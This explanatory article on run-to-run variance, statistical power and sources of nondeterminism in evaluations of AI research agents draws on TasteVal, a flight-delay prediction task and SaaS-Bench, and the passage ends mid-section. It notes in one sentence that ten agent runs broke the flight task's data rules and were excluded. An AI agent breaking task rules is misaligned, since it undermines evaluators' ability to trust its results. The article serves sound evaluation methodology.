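# Run-to-run variance and sample size in evaluations of long-running research agents

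## What is measured when a research agent is run more than once?

An AI research agent is a software system that works on a research problem for hours or days with little or no human help. It consists of a large language model, which is a program that reads and produces text, and a scaffold, which is the program that runs the model. The scaffold gives the model tools, such as a command line or web search, and controls how much of the earlier work the model can see and when the work continues or stops. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer Anthropic, says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and scaffold together.

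A research agent proposes an experiment, runs it and uses the result to choose the next one, until a budget of time or computing power runs out. In a small example, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) gave agents a working program that predicts whether a US airline flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. Each agent could rewrite the program and run up to 40 experiments of at most two minutes each. The researchers then scored the final version on one million flights the agent had never seen. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the starting program scored 0.7148.

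The flight problem, together with its data, rules and scoring method, is a task. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction to the final result, and the score is the number the evaluator gives that result. Papers also call a run a trial, a trajectory or a seed. The term "seed" comes from the starting number of a random-number generator, but its use doesn't necessarily mean that chance was controlled. In the main repeated runs of the flight experiment, the seed was only a label that the code never read.

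### One run is one draw

An evaluator who compares agents wants to know each agent's expected result, which is its average score over all the runs it might have made on the task under the same settings. The evaluator cannot observe this average directly and has to estimate it from a few runs, each of which is one draw from the possible results.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on a question as s = x + ε, where x is the mean score on that question and ε is a random part that averages to zero. Miller's framework suits tests with hundreds or thousands of questions, where the random parts largely cancel, but they cancel far less in a benchmark for research agents, which may have eight tasks. In a single-pass example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks, and one task in the family contributed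 an advantage of 0.300. The first run alone cannot show whether a second run of both configurations would repeat that advantage or wipe it out.

Suppose an agent scores 40, 44, 52, 54 and 60 points in five runs at one task. Its mean score is 50, and the runs' distances from that mean are 10, 6, 2, 4 and 10. The squares of these distances add up to 256, and dividing by the number of runs minus one gives 64. The square root of 64 is the run-to-run standard deviation, 8 points, which is the typical distance of one run from the agent's mean. More runs would give a more precise estimate of this number but would not make it smaller, because it describes the agent's behaviour on the task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six agents 52 times each on the flight task, and the median agent had a standard deviation of 0.0107.

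The standard error measures the uncertainty of the estimated mean. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 8/√5, or about 3.6 points. Unlike the standard deviation, it shrinks as runs are added, but halving it takes four times as many runs, or twenty instead of five.

A 95 percent interval turns the standard error into a range. If an evaluator repeated the whole study many times and computed a new interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true mean. Miller uses the usual formula, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 43 to 57 in the example. That formula assumes many observations. With five runs, the standard deviation is only a rough estimate, so the textbook correction for small samples (Student's t distribution) replaces 1.96 with 2.78. This widens the interval to 40 to 60, which is as wide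 as the range of the five scores.

Published error bars do not always show the same quantity, and the difference is large when there are few runs. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of operations research problems, reports standard deviations across three runs of one agent and labels them as descriptive estimates, not confidence intervals. The largest was 0.065, for the pass rate on easy tasks. A 95 percent confidence interval around that mean pass rate, corrected for the small number of runs, would extend about 0.16 in each direction (own calculation), some two and a half times as far. Even the 0.065 may be too small, since the benchmark's developers picked one of the three runs for its closeness to the results in their main table.

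Comparing two agents adds a second source of uncertainty, because each arm of the study (one agent with all its runs) has its own standard error. Suppose a second agent also makes five runs at the invented task, with a mean of 56 and the same standard deviation of 8. The observed difference is 6 points. Its standard error combines those of both arms, √(3.6² + 3.6²), or about 5.1 points, and the corrected 95 percent interval for the difference runs from roughly −6 to 18. The data are therefore consistent with the second agent being much better than the first or somewhat worse.

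A study's power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists, where "detects" means that the 95 percent interval excludes zero. In the example, the power to detect a real difference of 6 points is about one in five (own calculation), so a study of this size would usually miss the better agent. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a design would detect with a stated power, by convention 80 percent. For two arms of five runs with a standard deviation of 8, it is about 16 points (own calculation), twice the standard deviation. Failure to detect a smaller difference is weak evidence that the agents are equal.

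All of this concerns a single task. To draw conclusions about research in general, an evaluator also has to treat the tasks as a sample from the many that could have been written. Miller makes this assumption about test questions, and it matters more for research agents because their benchmarks have so few tasks.

### Why a score says little about choices

A research agent's final score combines execution and prioritization quality. Execution means writing code that works, finding bugs and keeping a long training job running. Prioritization quality is how well the agent chooses which directions and experiments to pursue, continue or drop. An agent that picks an excellent experiment but spoils it with a bug can get the same score as one that picks uninteresting experiments but improves steadily through careful tuning.

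*Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports repeated runs of agents set to improve machine-learning methods for scientific problems, and the gains came from different sources on different benchmarks. On Mars-Bench, the agent made a large gain in every run, mainly by using a stronger backbone, the general-purpose network on which the rest of the method is built. Swapping in a better network is sound engineering, but it is a poor test of whether an agent can tell a promising direction from a dead end. On PFDelta, success depended on a non-obvious reformulation of the training objective, which the agent found in two of four runs. A single run would have made the agent look either insightful or unremarkable. Even four runs leave the success rate very uncertain, since two successes in four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent (own calculation).

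A direct measure of prioritization quality would therefore hold execution constant and vary only who or what sets the priorities. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) built a benchmark this way in *TasteVal*.

### TasteVal and the compute multiplier

TasteVal splits the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model under evaluation, describes experiments at a high level and interprets the results, but may not write or run experiment code. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8 in the Claude Code scaffold, implements and runs each experiment and reports the results, without drawing conclusions or suggesting a next step. A monitor checks each experiment description before it reaches the Coder and rejects any that would leave research decisions to the Coder. A second monitor checks the Coder's reports to the Researcher.

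The eight tasks all come from AI research and development. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that solutions do not leak into training data, but they published one task that they did not use. In it, the Researcher must select 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. The Coder trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is the model's average prediction error across the languages, weighted equally. The pool holds about 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so the Researcher must decide how hard to filter, how often to repeat the scarce Zulu text, and which of these questions to test first. The first experiment in the published example uses equal shares of all nine languages and no filtering, as a baseline for later experiments.

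Each run gets one H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI training, and ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours of elapsed time. Thinking uses no processor time. The strongest models proposed around 23 to 25 experiments per run, and the median run by a model lasted 48 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times on each task it attempted, or 48 times for a model that attempted all eight. During a run, the Researcher sees its score on a validation set, but the final score comes from a separate, hidden test set.

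For comparison, 24 human experts directed the same Coder under the same budgets, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting the results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline, so matching it is harder than matching the average expert.

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the experimental compute the reference researcher needs to reach a score divided by the compute the agent needs to reach it. If the researcher finishes at a certain score after the full 40 hours and the agent first reaches that score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2x. Because two runs rarely end at the same score, Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker run's final score and count that run's entire budget as the compute it needed. An agent that ends its 40 hours at a score the researcher passed after 10 therefore receives 10/40, or 0.25x.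 They average over runs and then over tasks with the geometric mean, so a run at 4x and a run at 0.25x average to 1x.

Expressing skill as compute is useful in practice because a Researcher with a multiplier of 2x gets as much from an hour of experiments as the baseline expert gets from two. This saves time on the same hardware, but the Researcher could not necessarily manage with half as many processors, because TasteVal runs experiments one after another and each can build on the last. Once a model has passed the expert's best score, a direct comparison shows how soon it did so but not how much further its score rose. For the newest models, Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use the runs of a strong model, Claude Opus 5.0, as the reference and convert the result into expert units. They also report a performance multiplier, which compares only final scores, regardless of compute, on a scale where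 a deliberately weak submission counts as 0 and the expert baseline as 1.

On the compute multiplier the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.30x, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 4.8 do the tasks both as a Researcher directing the Coder and as a single agent doing everything. The multipliers were 0.84x and 0.80x, respectively, which suggests that splitting the work does not distort the result much, but the 95 percent interval for their ratio, 0.69 to 1.67, leaves room for a considerable effect in either direction. Splitting the work also removes only one of the factors that make a final score hard to interpret. A Researcher can still get lucky with a bad choice or see a well-chosen experiment fail by chance, so evaluators still have to infer prioritization quality from outcomes over several runs.

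The transcripts show the choices more directly. In the strongest human runs, researchers used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between repeats of the same training job, and later discarded any improvement from a single job that was smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, among the highest-scoring models, rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. Choosing well during a run includes recognizing when a better result is only noise, which evaluators must also do when they compare runs.

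TasteVal covers the design of experiments and the interpretation of their results, but not the choice of research problem, which each task fixes in advance. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a LessWrong essay, calls choosing a problem strategic taste and choosing how to pursue it tactical taste. TasteVal tests tactical taste, and it makes the work easier by supplying a clean validation score for every task. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, although four tasks were too few for the drop to be statistically significant.

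*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides the closest measurement of how well models choose a research direction, though it tests judgements of proposals rather than research runs. It asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and scored them by agreement with experienced researchers. Over 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. These judgements are easy to repeat because they don't require days of experiments. But they are scored against expert opinion, and nobody carries out both proposals to see which would have turned out better.

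## Why do identical runs end differently?

Two runs are identical if they start with the same model, scaffold, instructions and budget. Chance still affects them at many points, from the choice of a single word to the final scoring. Most of the resulting differences are trivial, but an agent acts on its own earlier output, so even a trivial difference near the start can change the rest of the run.

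### Randomness in the model's output

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A program called the decoder then picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance, and at temperature 0 the decoder always takes the most probable token.

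*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes an agent as a loop around token sampling. The model's output becomes an action, such as a web search or a code edit, and the resulting observation is added to what the model reads before its next output. One sampled token can therefore change a search query, and the search results then change the probabilities of everything that follows. Sampling uses a pseudo-random number generator, so an evaluator can repeat it by fixing the generator's state, the model's weights, the exact input and the arithmetic. An evaluator who uses a model on a commercial provider's servers controls few of these.

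Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, but the output still varies. Horace He (2025) explains why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities when the server is busy and when it is quiet. The variation is often blamed on parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, but this is not the main cause in text generation, because the model's calculations give the same result each time a server repeats them on the same batch.

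*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that these differences matter when the two most likely tokens have almost the same probability. Thinking Machines gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. That software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process a batch of requests in a separate test.

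Rounding also shifts the probabilities at temperatures above 0, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), so fixing the random seed does not guarantee the same draw.

A fully deterministic agent would be easier to debug, but repeating its runs would not help an evaluator estimate its expected result. Ten runs with the same instruction would all produce the same result, and a slightly reworded instruction might produce a quite different one.

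### Tools, machines and time limits

Carefully controlling an agent's environment removes much of the variation on short tasks. *ContractBench* (2026) used a simulated clock, seeded randomness, fixed model versions and temperature 0. Repeated runs agreed in 86.6 percent of 733 model-task combinations, and most disagreements came from a small set of timing-sensitive tasks. Research agents rarely work under such control. They read live websites, install software and wait for real machines, and a random seed does not affect any of these.

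Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured how machine resources affect results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents solve through a command line. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processing power. When Anthropic enforced the recommended resources as a hard limit, a momentary peak in memory use could kill the container, and 5.8 percent of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Without a limit, only 0.5 percent failed for this reason, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

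That gap is between different machine setups, so it does not measure the spread between identical runs. But it does show that a memory limit can turn a small difference in behaviour into a failure. On one task, which required fitting a statistical model, some models began by installing a standard collection of Python packages and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less memory. Anthropic reports this as a difference between models, but it would also appear between runs of a single agent that sometimes installs the packages and sometimes writes the mathematics from scratch.

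Identical runs can also end differently because of problems with the connection to the model. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks, encountered refused requests, timeouts and truncated answers when it used the same models through different providers. Anthropic noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because servers respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but did not measure the effect. Generous time limits reduce such problems. Under TasteVal's 120-hour limit, Jaffe and Sherburn found that provider errors blocked an agent for more than 100 minutes in 0.8 percent of runs, and that 1.3 percent of the models' runs reached the limit.

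### Training jobs and scorers

The experiments a research agent launches are themselves random. Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order, both of which depend on a seed. Even with the same seed, two training jobs can differ when they use operations whose order depends on which processor finishes first. Thinking Machines points out that text generation avoids these operations, but a step in a widely used method for training language models runs considerably slower without them. In TasteVal, the Coder can also implement the same description in several correct but slightly different ways.

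Scoring adds noise at the end of a run. Some benchmarks use a second language model as the grader, and a grader that samples its output may give the same submission different marks. This kind of noise also affects a research run before it ends, because the agent uses validation scores to decide what to try next.

### How small differences grow

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) examined where runs diverge. They combined three models with two scaffolds and ran each combination ten times at each of two temperatures on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests. They compared pairs of runs on the same problem and recorded the first token that differed.

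The runs diverged almost immediately. Runs of DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, first differed at a median of token 5, about 0.5 percent of the way through, when the model ran in a simple scaffold at its recommended temperature of 1.0. At temperature 0, the median was token 56. For the general-purpose model Qwen3-32B, lowering the temperature to 0 moved the median from token 9 to token 32.

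This delay did not make the scores steadier. The standard deviation of the benchmark score was not lower at temperature 0 in any of the six combinations, and it was higher in four, though with ten runs per setting each of these increases could be chance (own calculation). DeepSWE-preview also solved fewer problems at temperature 0 than at temperature 1.0 in the same scaffold (20.4 percent versus 31.4 percent), so an evaluator who chose temperature 0 for stability would have measured a weaker agent.

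One of their examples follows two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0. The task was to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

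In the example, runs that first differed in a phrase ended in opposite results. The phrase may not have decided the outcome, though, because the agent made many more choices in each run after token 94. To measure the phrase's effect, a researcher would have to restart the agent many times from just after each version of the phrase and compare the success rates, and Bjarnason and colleagues report no such test.

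Most differences between runs probably do no harm. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 short office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting. The simulated tools always returned the same answer to the same request, so all the variation came from the models. Runs often differed in details such as the wording of a search, but these differences had no detectable relation to success. Agents did succeed less often when the tools they used, or the order in which they used them, varied more between runs. The success rate was 90.2 percent where the tool sequence was stable and 61.2 percent where it was less stable. Part of this gap may reflect the tasks, since an unclear request can make an agent both less consistent and less successful.

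Yagubyan also found that 60 percent of first differences between runs arose in the first two steps, but these tasks averaged only about two or three tool calls, so the runs had few later steps in which to diverge.

### A model with one early choice

Differences between runs should matter most when they change the direction of the research. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent starts by choosing between a good direction, which leads to 70 points on average, and a poor one, which leads to 40. It picks each half the time and never reconsiders. Everything that happens later adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 points.

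The agent's mean score is 55. Each direction's average lies 15 points from that mean, so the run-to-run standard deviation is √(15² + 5²), or about 15.8 points. But the scores form two peaks, around 40 and 70, and only about 2 percent of runs score between 50 and 60 (own calculation). A single bell-shaped curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put about 25 percent of runs in that range.

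An evaluator who sees only mean scores also cannot tell whether one agent is better than another because of prioritization or execution. An agent that picks the good direction 70 percent of the time averages 61 points, with peaks still at 40 and 70. An agent that picks the good direction no more often than the original, but executes well enough to gain 6 points in either direction, also averages 61, with peaks at 46 and 76.

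With only a few runs, an evaluator can miss the second peak. If the original agent makes three runs, there is a 25 percent chance that all three take the same direction. The evaluator would then see only the later noise and typically estimate a standard deviation of about 5 points, a third of the true value.

Real tasks may offer several important choices, which would produce scores between the two peaks. In *Automating ML for Science*, two of four PFDelta runs found the decisive reformulation. This fits the two-peaked pattern, but four runs are too few to establish it. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores for the whole benchmark were close to bell-shaped in 11 of 12 cases. This is weak evidence about individual tasks, because each score combines 500 of them and a single task can only end in success or failure.

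### Acting on noise inside a run

After the opening choice, an agent judges its direction by the results of its experiments, which are noisy. Jaffe and Sherburn measured part of this noise while testing how well models predict experiment outcomes. They took 24 experiments from TasteVal runs, six from each of four tasks, ran each one nine times with new training seeds, and scored every result again.

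They expressed the noise relative to the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the same run. By this measure, a forecaster who knew an experiment's true average score would still miss a single result by at least 0.21 of that change, while one who repeated the run's last score would miss by 0.61. The true noise is larger, because the test left out the variation that arises when the Coder implements the same description again.

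If the noise is normally distributed, an average error of 0.21 implies a standard deviation of about 0.26 for one result and 0.37 for the difference between two (own calculation). A real improvement a quarter the size of the typical change would then look like a decline about one time in four.

Picking the best of several results makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent tries five variants of a method, none of which helps. The best of the five will score, on average, 1.16 standard deviations of the noise above its true value (own calculation). The agent adopts this variant and uses its score as the one to beat. A later change that brings a real improvement of one standard deviation will then fail to beat that score 55 percent of the time. An agent that trusts single results would drop this useful change and go on refining a useless variant. If a different variant scored highest by chance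 in another run with the same settings, the two runs would go on to refine different methods.

Repeating an experiment makes an agent less likely to mistake noise for an improvement. Running it four times halves the noise in the average, but uses budget that could have gone to three other experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments in TasteVal, unlike the strongest human experts. It also tended to bundle several training jobs into one experiment, while the humans typically changed one thing at a time. When Claude Opus 4.8 worked as a single agent that also wrote the code, it was slightly more likely to chase improvements that were only noise in the validation score. Jaffe and Sherburn base these comparisons on the transcripts and do not estimate how much the habits add to the spread between runs.

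### Do longer runs vary more?

Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer runs to vary more because an early difference has more steps in which to grow, but they did not test this by comparing runs of different lengths. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), a paper on training agents, argues that the variance of final results can grow exponentially with the number of steps, since any later mistake can ruin a run that has gone well so far. This argument is theoretical and applies best to tasks where mistakes are permanent.

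Many research mistakes are reversible, so an agent that notices a dead end can go back and use the remaining time on something better. Suppose that the agent in the two-peaked model recovers from 80 percent of its poor starts and finishes those runs at 65 points on average. Its mean rises from 55 to 65, and its standard deviation falls from 15.8 to 10 (own calculation). In this example, a longer run reduces the spread, provided the agent can tell a poor direction from an unlucky result. Runs can also converge on the same failure. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026), which proposes a measure of how far identical runs drift apart, notes that agents may be consistent but wrong.

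The closest measurement is in *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), which tested ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. For the stronger models, the variance of success rates was at least 2.37 times as large among long tasks as among short ones. But this is variance between tasks, so it measures how unevenly a model performs across them, not how much identical runs of one task differ.

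Scores that record only success or failure would be a poor guide to how much runs diverge as tasks get longer. If each step of a task carries a 1 percent risk of fatal error, the standard deviation of the score is 0.29 for a task of 10 steps, 0.50 for 69 steps and 0.22 for 300 steps (own calculation). The standard deviation is lower at 300 steps because nearly every run fails.

Sorting completed runs by length does not solve the problem either, because a run may be long because it went wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. A sound test would follow many runs of one agent on the same research task and compare their scores after, say, 5, 10, 20 and 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recorded scores throughout each run and report how shorter budgets change the models' multipliers and rankings, but they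 do not report how the spread between runs of one model on one task changes.

There is therefore no direct evidence that longer research runs vary more or less than shorter ones. Long runs also have a source of variation that Bjarnason and colleagues excluded. Their scaffolds kept the complete history of each run, whereas TasteVal's scaffold summarizes or deletes older material once a run outgrows the model's context window. What an agent loses may affect what it tries next. A standard deviation measured on hour-long runs can't safely be applied to runs that last several days.

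## How much do scores vary between identical runs?

Measuring run-to-run spread well requires many runs, so most of the data come from tasks that take an agent minutes or hours. Only a handful of repeated runs exist for research that lasts several days. An average over hundreds of tasks can look steady even though the agent often solves a particular task in one run and fails it in the next.

### Averages over many tasks

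Most researchers run an agent on SWE-Bench-Verified only once and publish the percentage of problems it solved. Bjarnason and colleagues made ten identical runs with each agent, and the best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, depending on the agent and temperature. Qwen3-32B, using the R2E-Gym scaffold at its recommended temperature, solved 23.9 percent of the problems on average, but single runs ranged from 21.4 to 26.4 percent.

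The gap between the best and worst pass tends to widen with more passes, so the standard deviation is better for comparing studies. It was between 0.7 and 1.8 points across the twelve combinations of agent and temperature.

These numbers are small mainly because each score averages 500 problems. If an agent solves a problem with probability p, scoring 1 for success and 0 for failure, the standard deviation of its score on a single run of that problem is √(p(1 − p)). This is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 50 points on a 100-point scale. If N problems share the same p and their outcomes are independent, the binomial formula gives the standard deviation of the average as √(p(1 − p)/N).

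DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of the problems in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature. For p = 0.344, the formula gives a standard deviation of 47 points for one problem and 2.1 points for the average of 500 (own calculation). TasteVal has eight tasks, and for a pass-or-fail benchmark of that size the formula gives 17 points.

The measured standard deviation was 1.5 points rather than 2.1, partly because the problems are not equally hard. Problems that the agent always solves or never solves add nothing to the spread. The typical standard deviation on a single problem is about 34 points (own calculation, 1.5 × √500), or about 22 times that of the average score.

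DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9 percent of the problems at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 percent in all five. Five identical attempts would therefore include both successes and failures on about 37 percent of the problems (own calculation). The figure is 27 percent for Devstral-2, a stronger model that solved 63.5 percent on average in a simpler scaffold.

Scores vary more on smaller benchmarks because they average over fewer tasks. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three small models from nearly identical training runs. Their scores differed by 1.5 points on the 500 problems of SWE-Bench-Verified, but by 2.7 to 5.3 points on benchmarks of 50 to 127 tasks. By the binomial formula, a spread of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would grow to 3.0 points on 127 tasks and 4.7 on 50 (own calculation). The comparison is imperfect because the three models were not the same agent, although the paper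 attributes most of the variation to evaluation noise rather than training.

A score can also be steady because few task results change between runs. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's model Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks that took about 90 seconds each. Over five runs that differed only in the task seed, the average score was 90.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Astra earned full credit on 42 tasks in every run and on six tasks in none. Only the other two varied. The published figures imply that four runs scored 91.6 percent, while the fifth failed both and scored 87.6 percent (own calculation).

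Scores also vary little between runs when tasks are very hard. In the three repeated runs of *ORAgentBench*, the share of hard problems for which the agent found a feasible solution stayed low, with a standard deviation of 0.017. A small spread may therefore reflect tasks that are too easy or too hard for the agent, so it does not show that the agent would be consistent on tasks it can sometimes solve.

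### Fifty-two runs of each agent on one task

A team that wants an agent for one job needs to know how much scores vary on that job. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured this variation on the flight task. They combined three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two open-weight models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) and ran each of the six agents 52 times. All 312 runs used the same data, instructions, budget and type of machine.

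The agents had to improve a program that trains an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees to make predictions. The model learns from 100,000 flights in 2005, using eight fields such as the airline, route and departure time. The agents can test each version of the program on 100,000 labelled flights from 2006. The final score is based on the hidden million flights, also from 2006. It is the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well the program ranks late flights above punctual ones. Each run was limited to 40 experiments and 18,000 seconds of processor time.

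The agents' mean scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a difference of 0.0095. The standard deviation between runs of the same agent ranged from 0.0096 to 0.0125. The median was 0.0107, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst agents' means. These figures exclude ten runs that broke the task's data rules; including them raises the median standard deviation to 0.0133. Across all 312 runs, two runs of the same agent differed by 0.0147 on average, and one pair in ten differed by more than 0.0285.

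Every run that followed the rules improved on the starting program, though the weakest did so by only 0.0007. The average improvement was about 0.026, and the run-to-run standard deviation was about two fifths of that (own calculation).

Almost all of this spread came from differences between the programs the agents delivered, rather than from the scoring. The standard error due to the choice of test flights was about 0.0005, and retraining a finished program from scratch changed its score by about 0.0002.

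Some of the variation between runs may come from the methods the agents chose to try. Among runs of the same agent, those that used more processor time tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). All 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the budget still carried out all 40 experiments, so they used less because their methods needed less processor time, not because they gave up early. The correlation does not prove that the more processor-intensive methods caused the higher scores, since an agent whose search is going well may also choose to use more processor time.

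Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared this spread with the effect of a better model by running the same three scaffolds 52 times each with GLM-5.3, a larger relative of GLM-5.3 Flash. The average score rose by 0.0091, or 0.87 of a run-to-run standard deviation, and the cost of a run at list prices rose about fifteenfold. If a team ran each model once, the smaller model would still score higher 28 percent of the time.

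The spread also depends on the data used for scoring. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained the delivered programs and tested them on a million flights from 2007. The median standard deviation fell to 0.0060, and the gap between the highest and lowest mean scores of the six original agents fell further, from 0.0095 on the 2006 flights to 0.0021. Six equally good agents with 52 runs each would show a gap of about 0.0021 by chance (own calculation). On the 2006 flights, chance would account for only about 0.0038 of the gap. The differences between agents across the 312 runs may therefore be largely specific to 2006, the year of the flights the agents used to tune their programs.

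Costs also varied between identical runs. In a smaller study with three runs per agent, the runs of Hermes with one of the models cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09 at list prices. Among the 25 agents with complete records, an agent's most expensive run typically cost 2.2 times as much as its cheapest.

All of these runs were short and cheap compared with a research project that lasts several days. The main 312 runs took two days, sixteen at a time, so they averaged at most about two and a half hours each (own calculation), while the median model run in TasteVal lasted 48 hours. The average cost of a run at list prices ranged from $0.45 to $1.34, depending on the agent. The flight task also allowed only one kind of work, improving a prediction program, so agents couldn't choose a completely different research direction. The task's standard deviation of two fifths of the average gain is the best-measured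 figure of its kind, but there is no reason to expect the same ratio in longer or more open research.

### Longer and more open-ended work

Scores can differ much more between identical runs on long office tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 tasks in 23 real web applications for work such as accounting, project management and customer records. Most tasks take more than 100 steps. An agent's score is the weighted share of checkpoints it passes, such as creating the right invoice.

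Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 0.214 and 0.679 in three attempts at one of these tasks, a workflow for handling an employee's grievance. The applications started in the same state each time. On a different task, processing an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70. The standard deviation in each of these three cases is between 0.35 and 0.38 (own calculation), more than a third of the scale. But Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 on the expense claim all three times.

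Scores can vary this much because later checkpoints depend on earlier ones. In another task, Claude Opus 4.6 registered a client company as a person on a form. That checkpoint was worth only 1 point out of 33, but the invoices, the payment and the account balance all depended on the client's record, so the run lost 10 points because of the mistake. An otherwise identical run without this mistake could have earned those points.

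Shi and colleagues chose these cases to show how far runs can diverge, so the cases are not typical. Across the whole benchmark, the best of three attempts scored about 8 points higher than a single attempt, averaged over four models. If scores were normally distributed, this would imply a standard deviation of roughly 10 points on a task (own calculation). The estimate is crude, because scores that jump between near-failure and near-success are not normally distributed, but it suggests that a spread of 35 points is exceptional. Shi and colleagues also write that runs vary most on tasks that involve several applications, but they support this with individual cases rather than a comparison of standard deviations.

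*PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had agents select data for post-training, the further training that makes a general language model more useful. In each of five rounds, an agent searched for data sets online, chose examples from them and received test scores for the model trained on its selection. Each round took about 30 minutes of the agent's time. The final scores came from separate tests in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code.

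Wang and colleagues report standard deviations over three seeds for one of the starting models. Most are between one and three points, but the largest is 6.9 points, for the code score of Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. For comparison, the most successful agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, raised scores by an average of 2.3 points across all subjects and starting models.

It is unclear whether these figures include variation in the agents' own behavior. Wang and colleagues mention three "training seeds" and nine independent runs, which would be one for each combination of three agents and three starting models. If so, only the training was repeated, and the standard deviations leave out any differences in the data an agent would choose on a second attempt. But Wang and colleagues also compare the choices one agent made in repeated runs with the same starting model, so at least some agents must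 have run more than once.

For each pair of runs, Wang and colleagues divided the number of data sets that both runs used by the number that at least one used. This overlap averaged 0.23 for two runs of the same agent with the same starting model. If both runs used equally many data sets, each would have shared about 37 percent of its data sets with the other (own calculation). The overlap between runs of different agents was only 0.07, so the agents did have recognizable preferences, but most of a run's selection would still have changed on a second attempt. Different selections may be equally good, so the overlap alone can't show how much they affected the score.

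The spread in agents' scores on open scientific problems depends heavily on the problem. *Automating ML for Science* reports percentage gains over a baseline for four runs of Claude Opus 4.6 on each benchmark. On Mars-Bench, the gains ranged from 44.3 to 47.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.5. On ATAT, they ranged from −0.3 to 0.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.5, as large as the average gain. An evaluator could recognize the success on Mars-Bench from any single run, but on ATAT would see either a small gain or a small loss, depending on the run.

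Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe two established benchmarks for research agents that also rely on repeated attempts. MLE-bench, a set of 75 data-science competitions from Kaggle, calls for at least three seeds because agents' results vary so much. RE-Bench, which compares agents with human experts on seven research-engineering problems, scores the best of k attempts. Neither practice measures the spread well, because three runs are too few and a best-of-k score depends on both the agent's average and its variation.

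### How much of the variation comes from the tasks?

Results in a benchmark vary because the tasks differ in difficulty and because an agent's runs at the same task differ. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the total variance that comes from the tasks:

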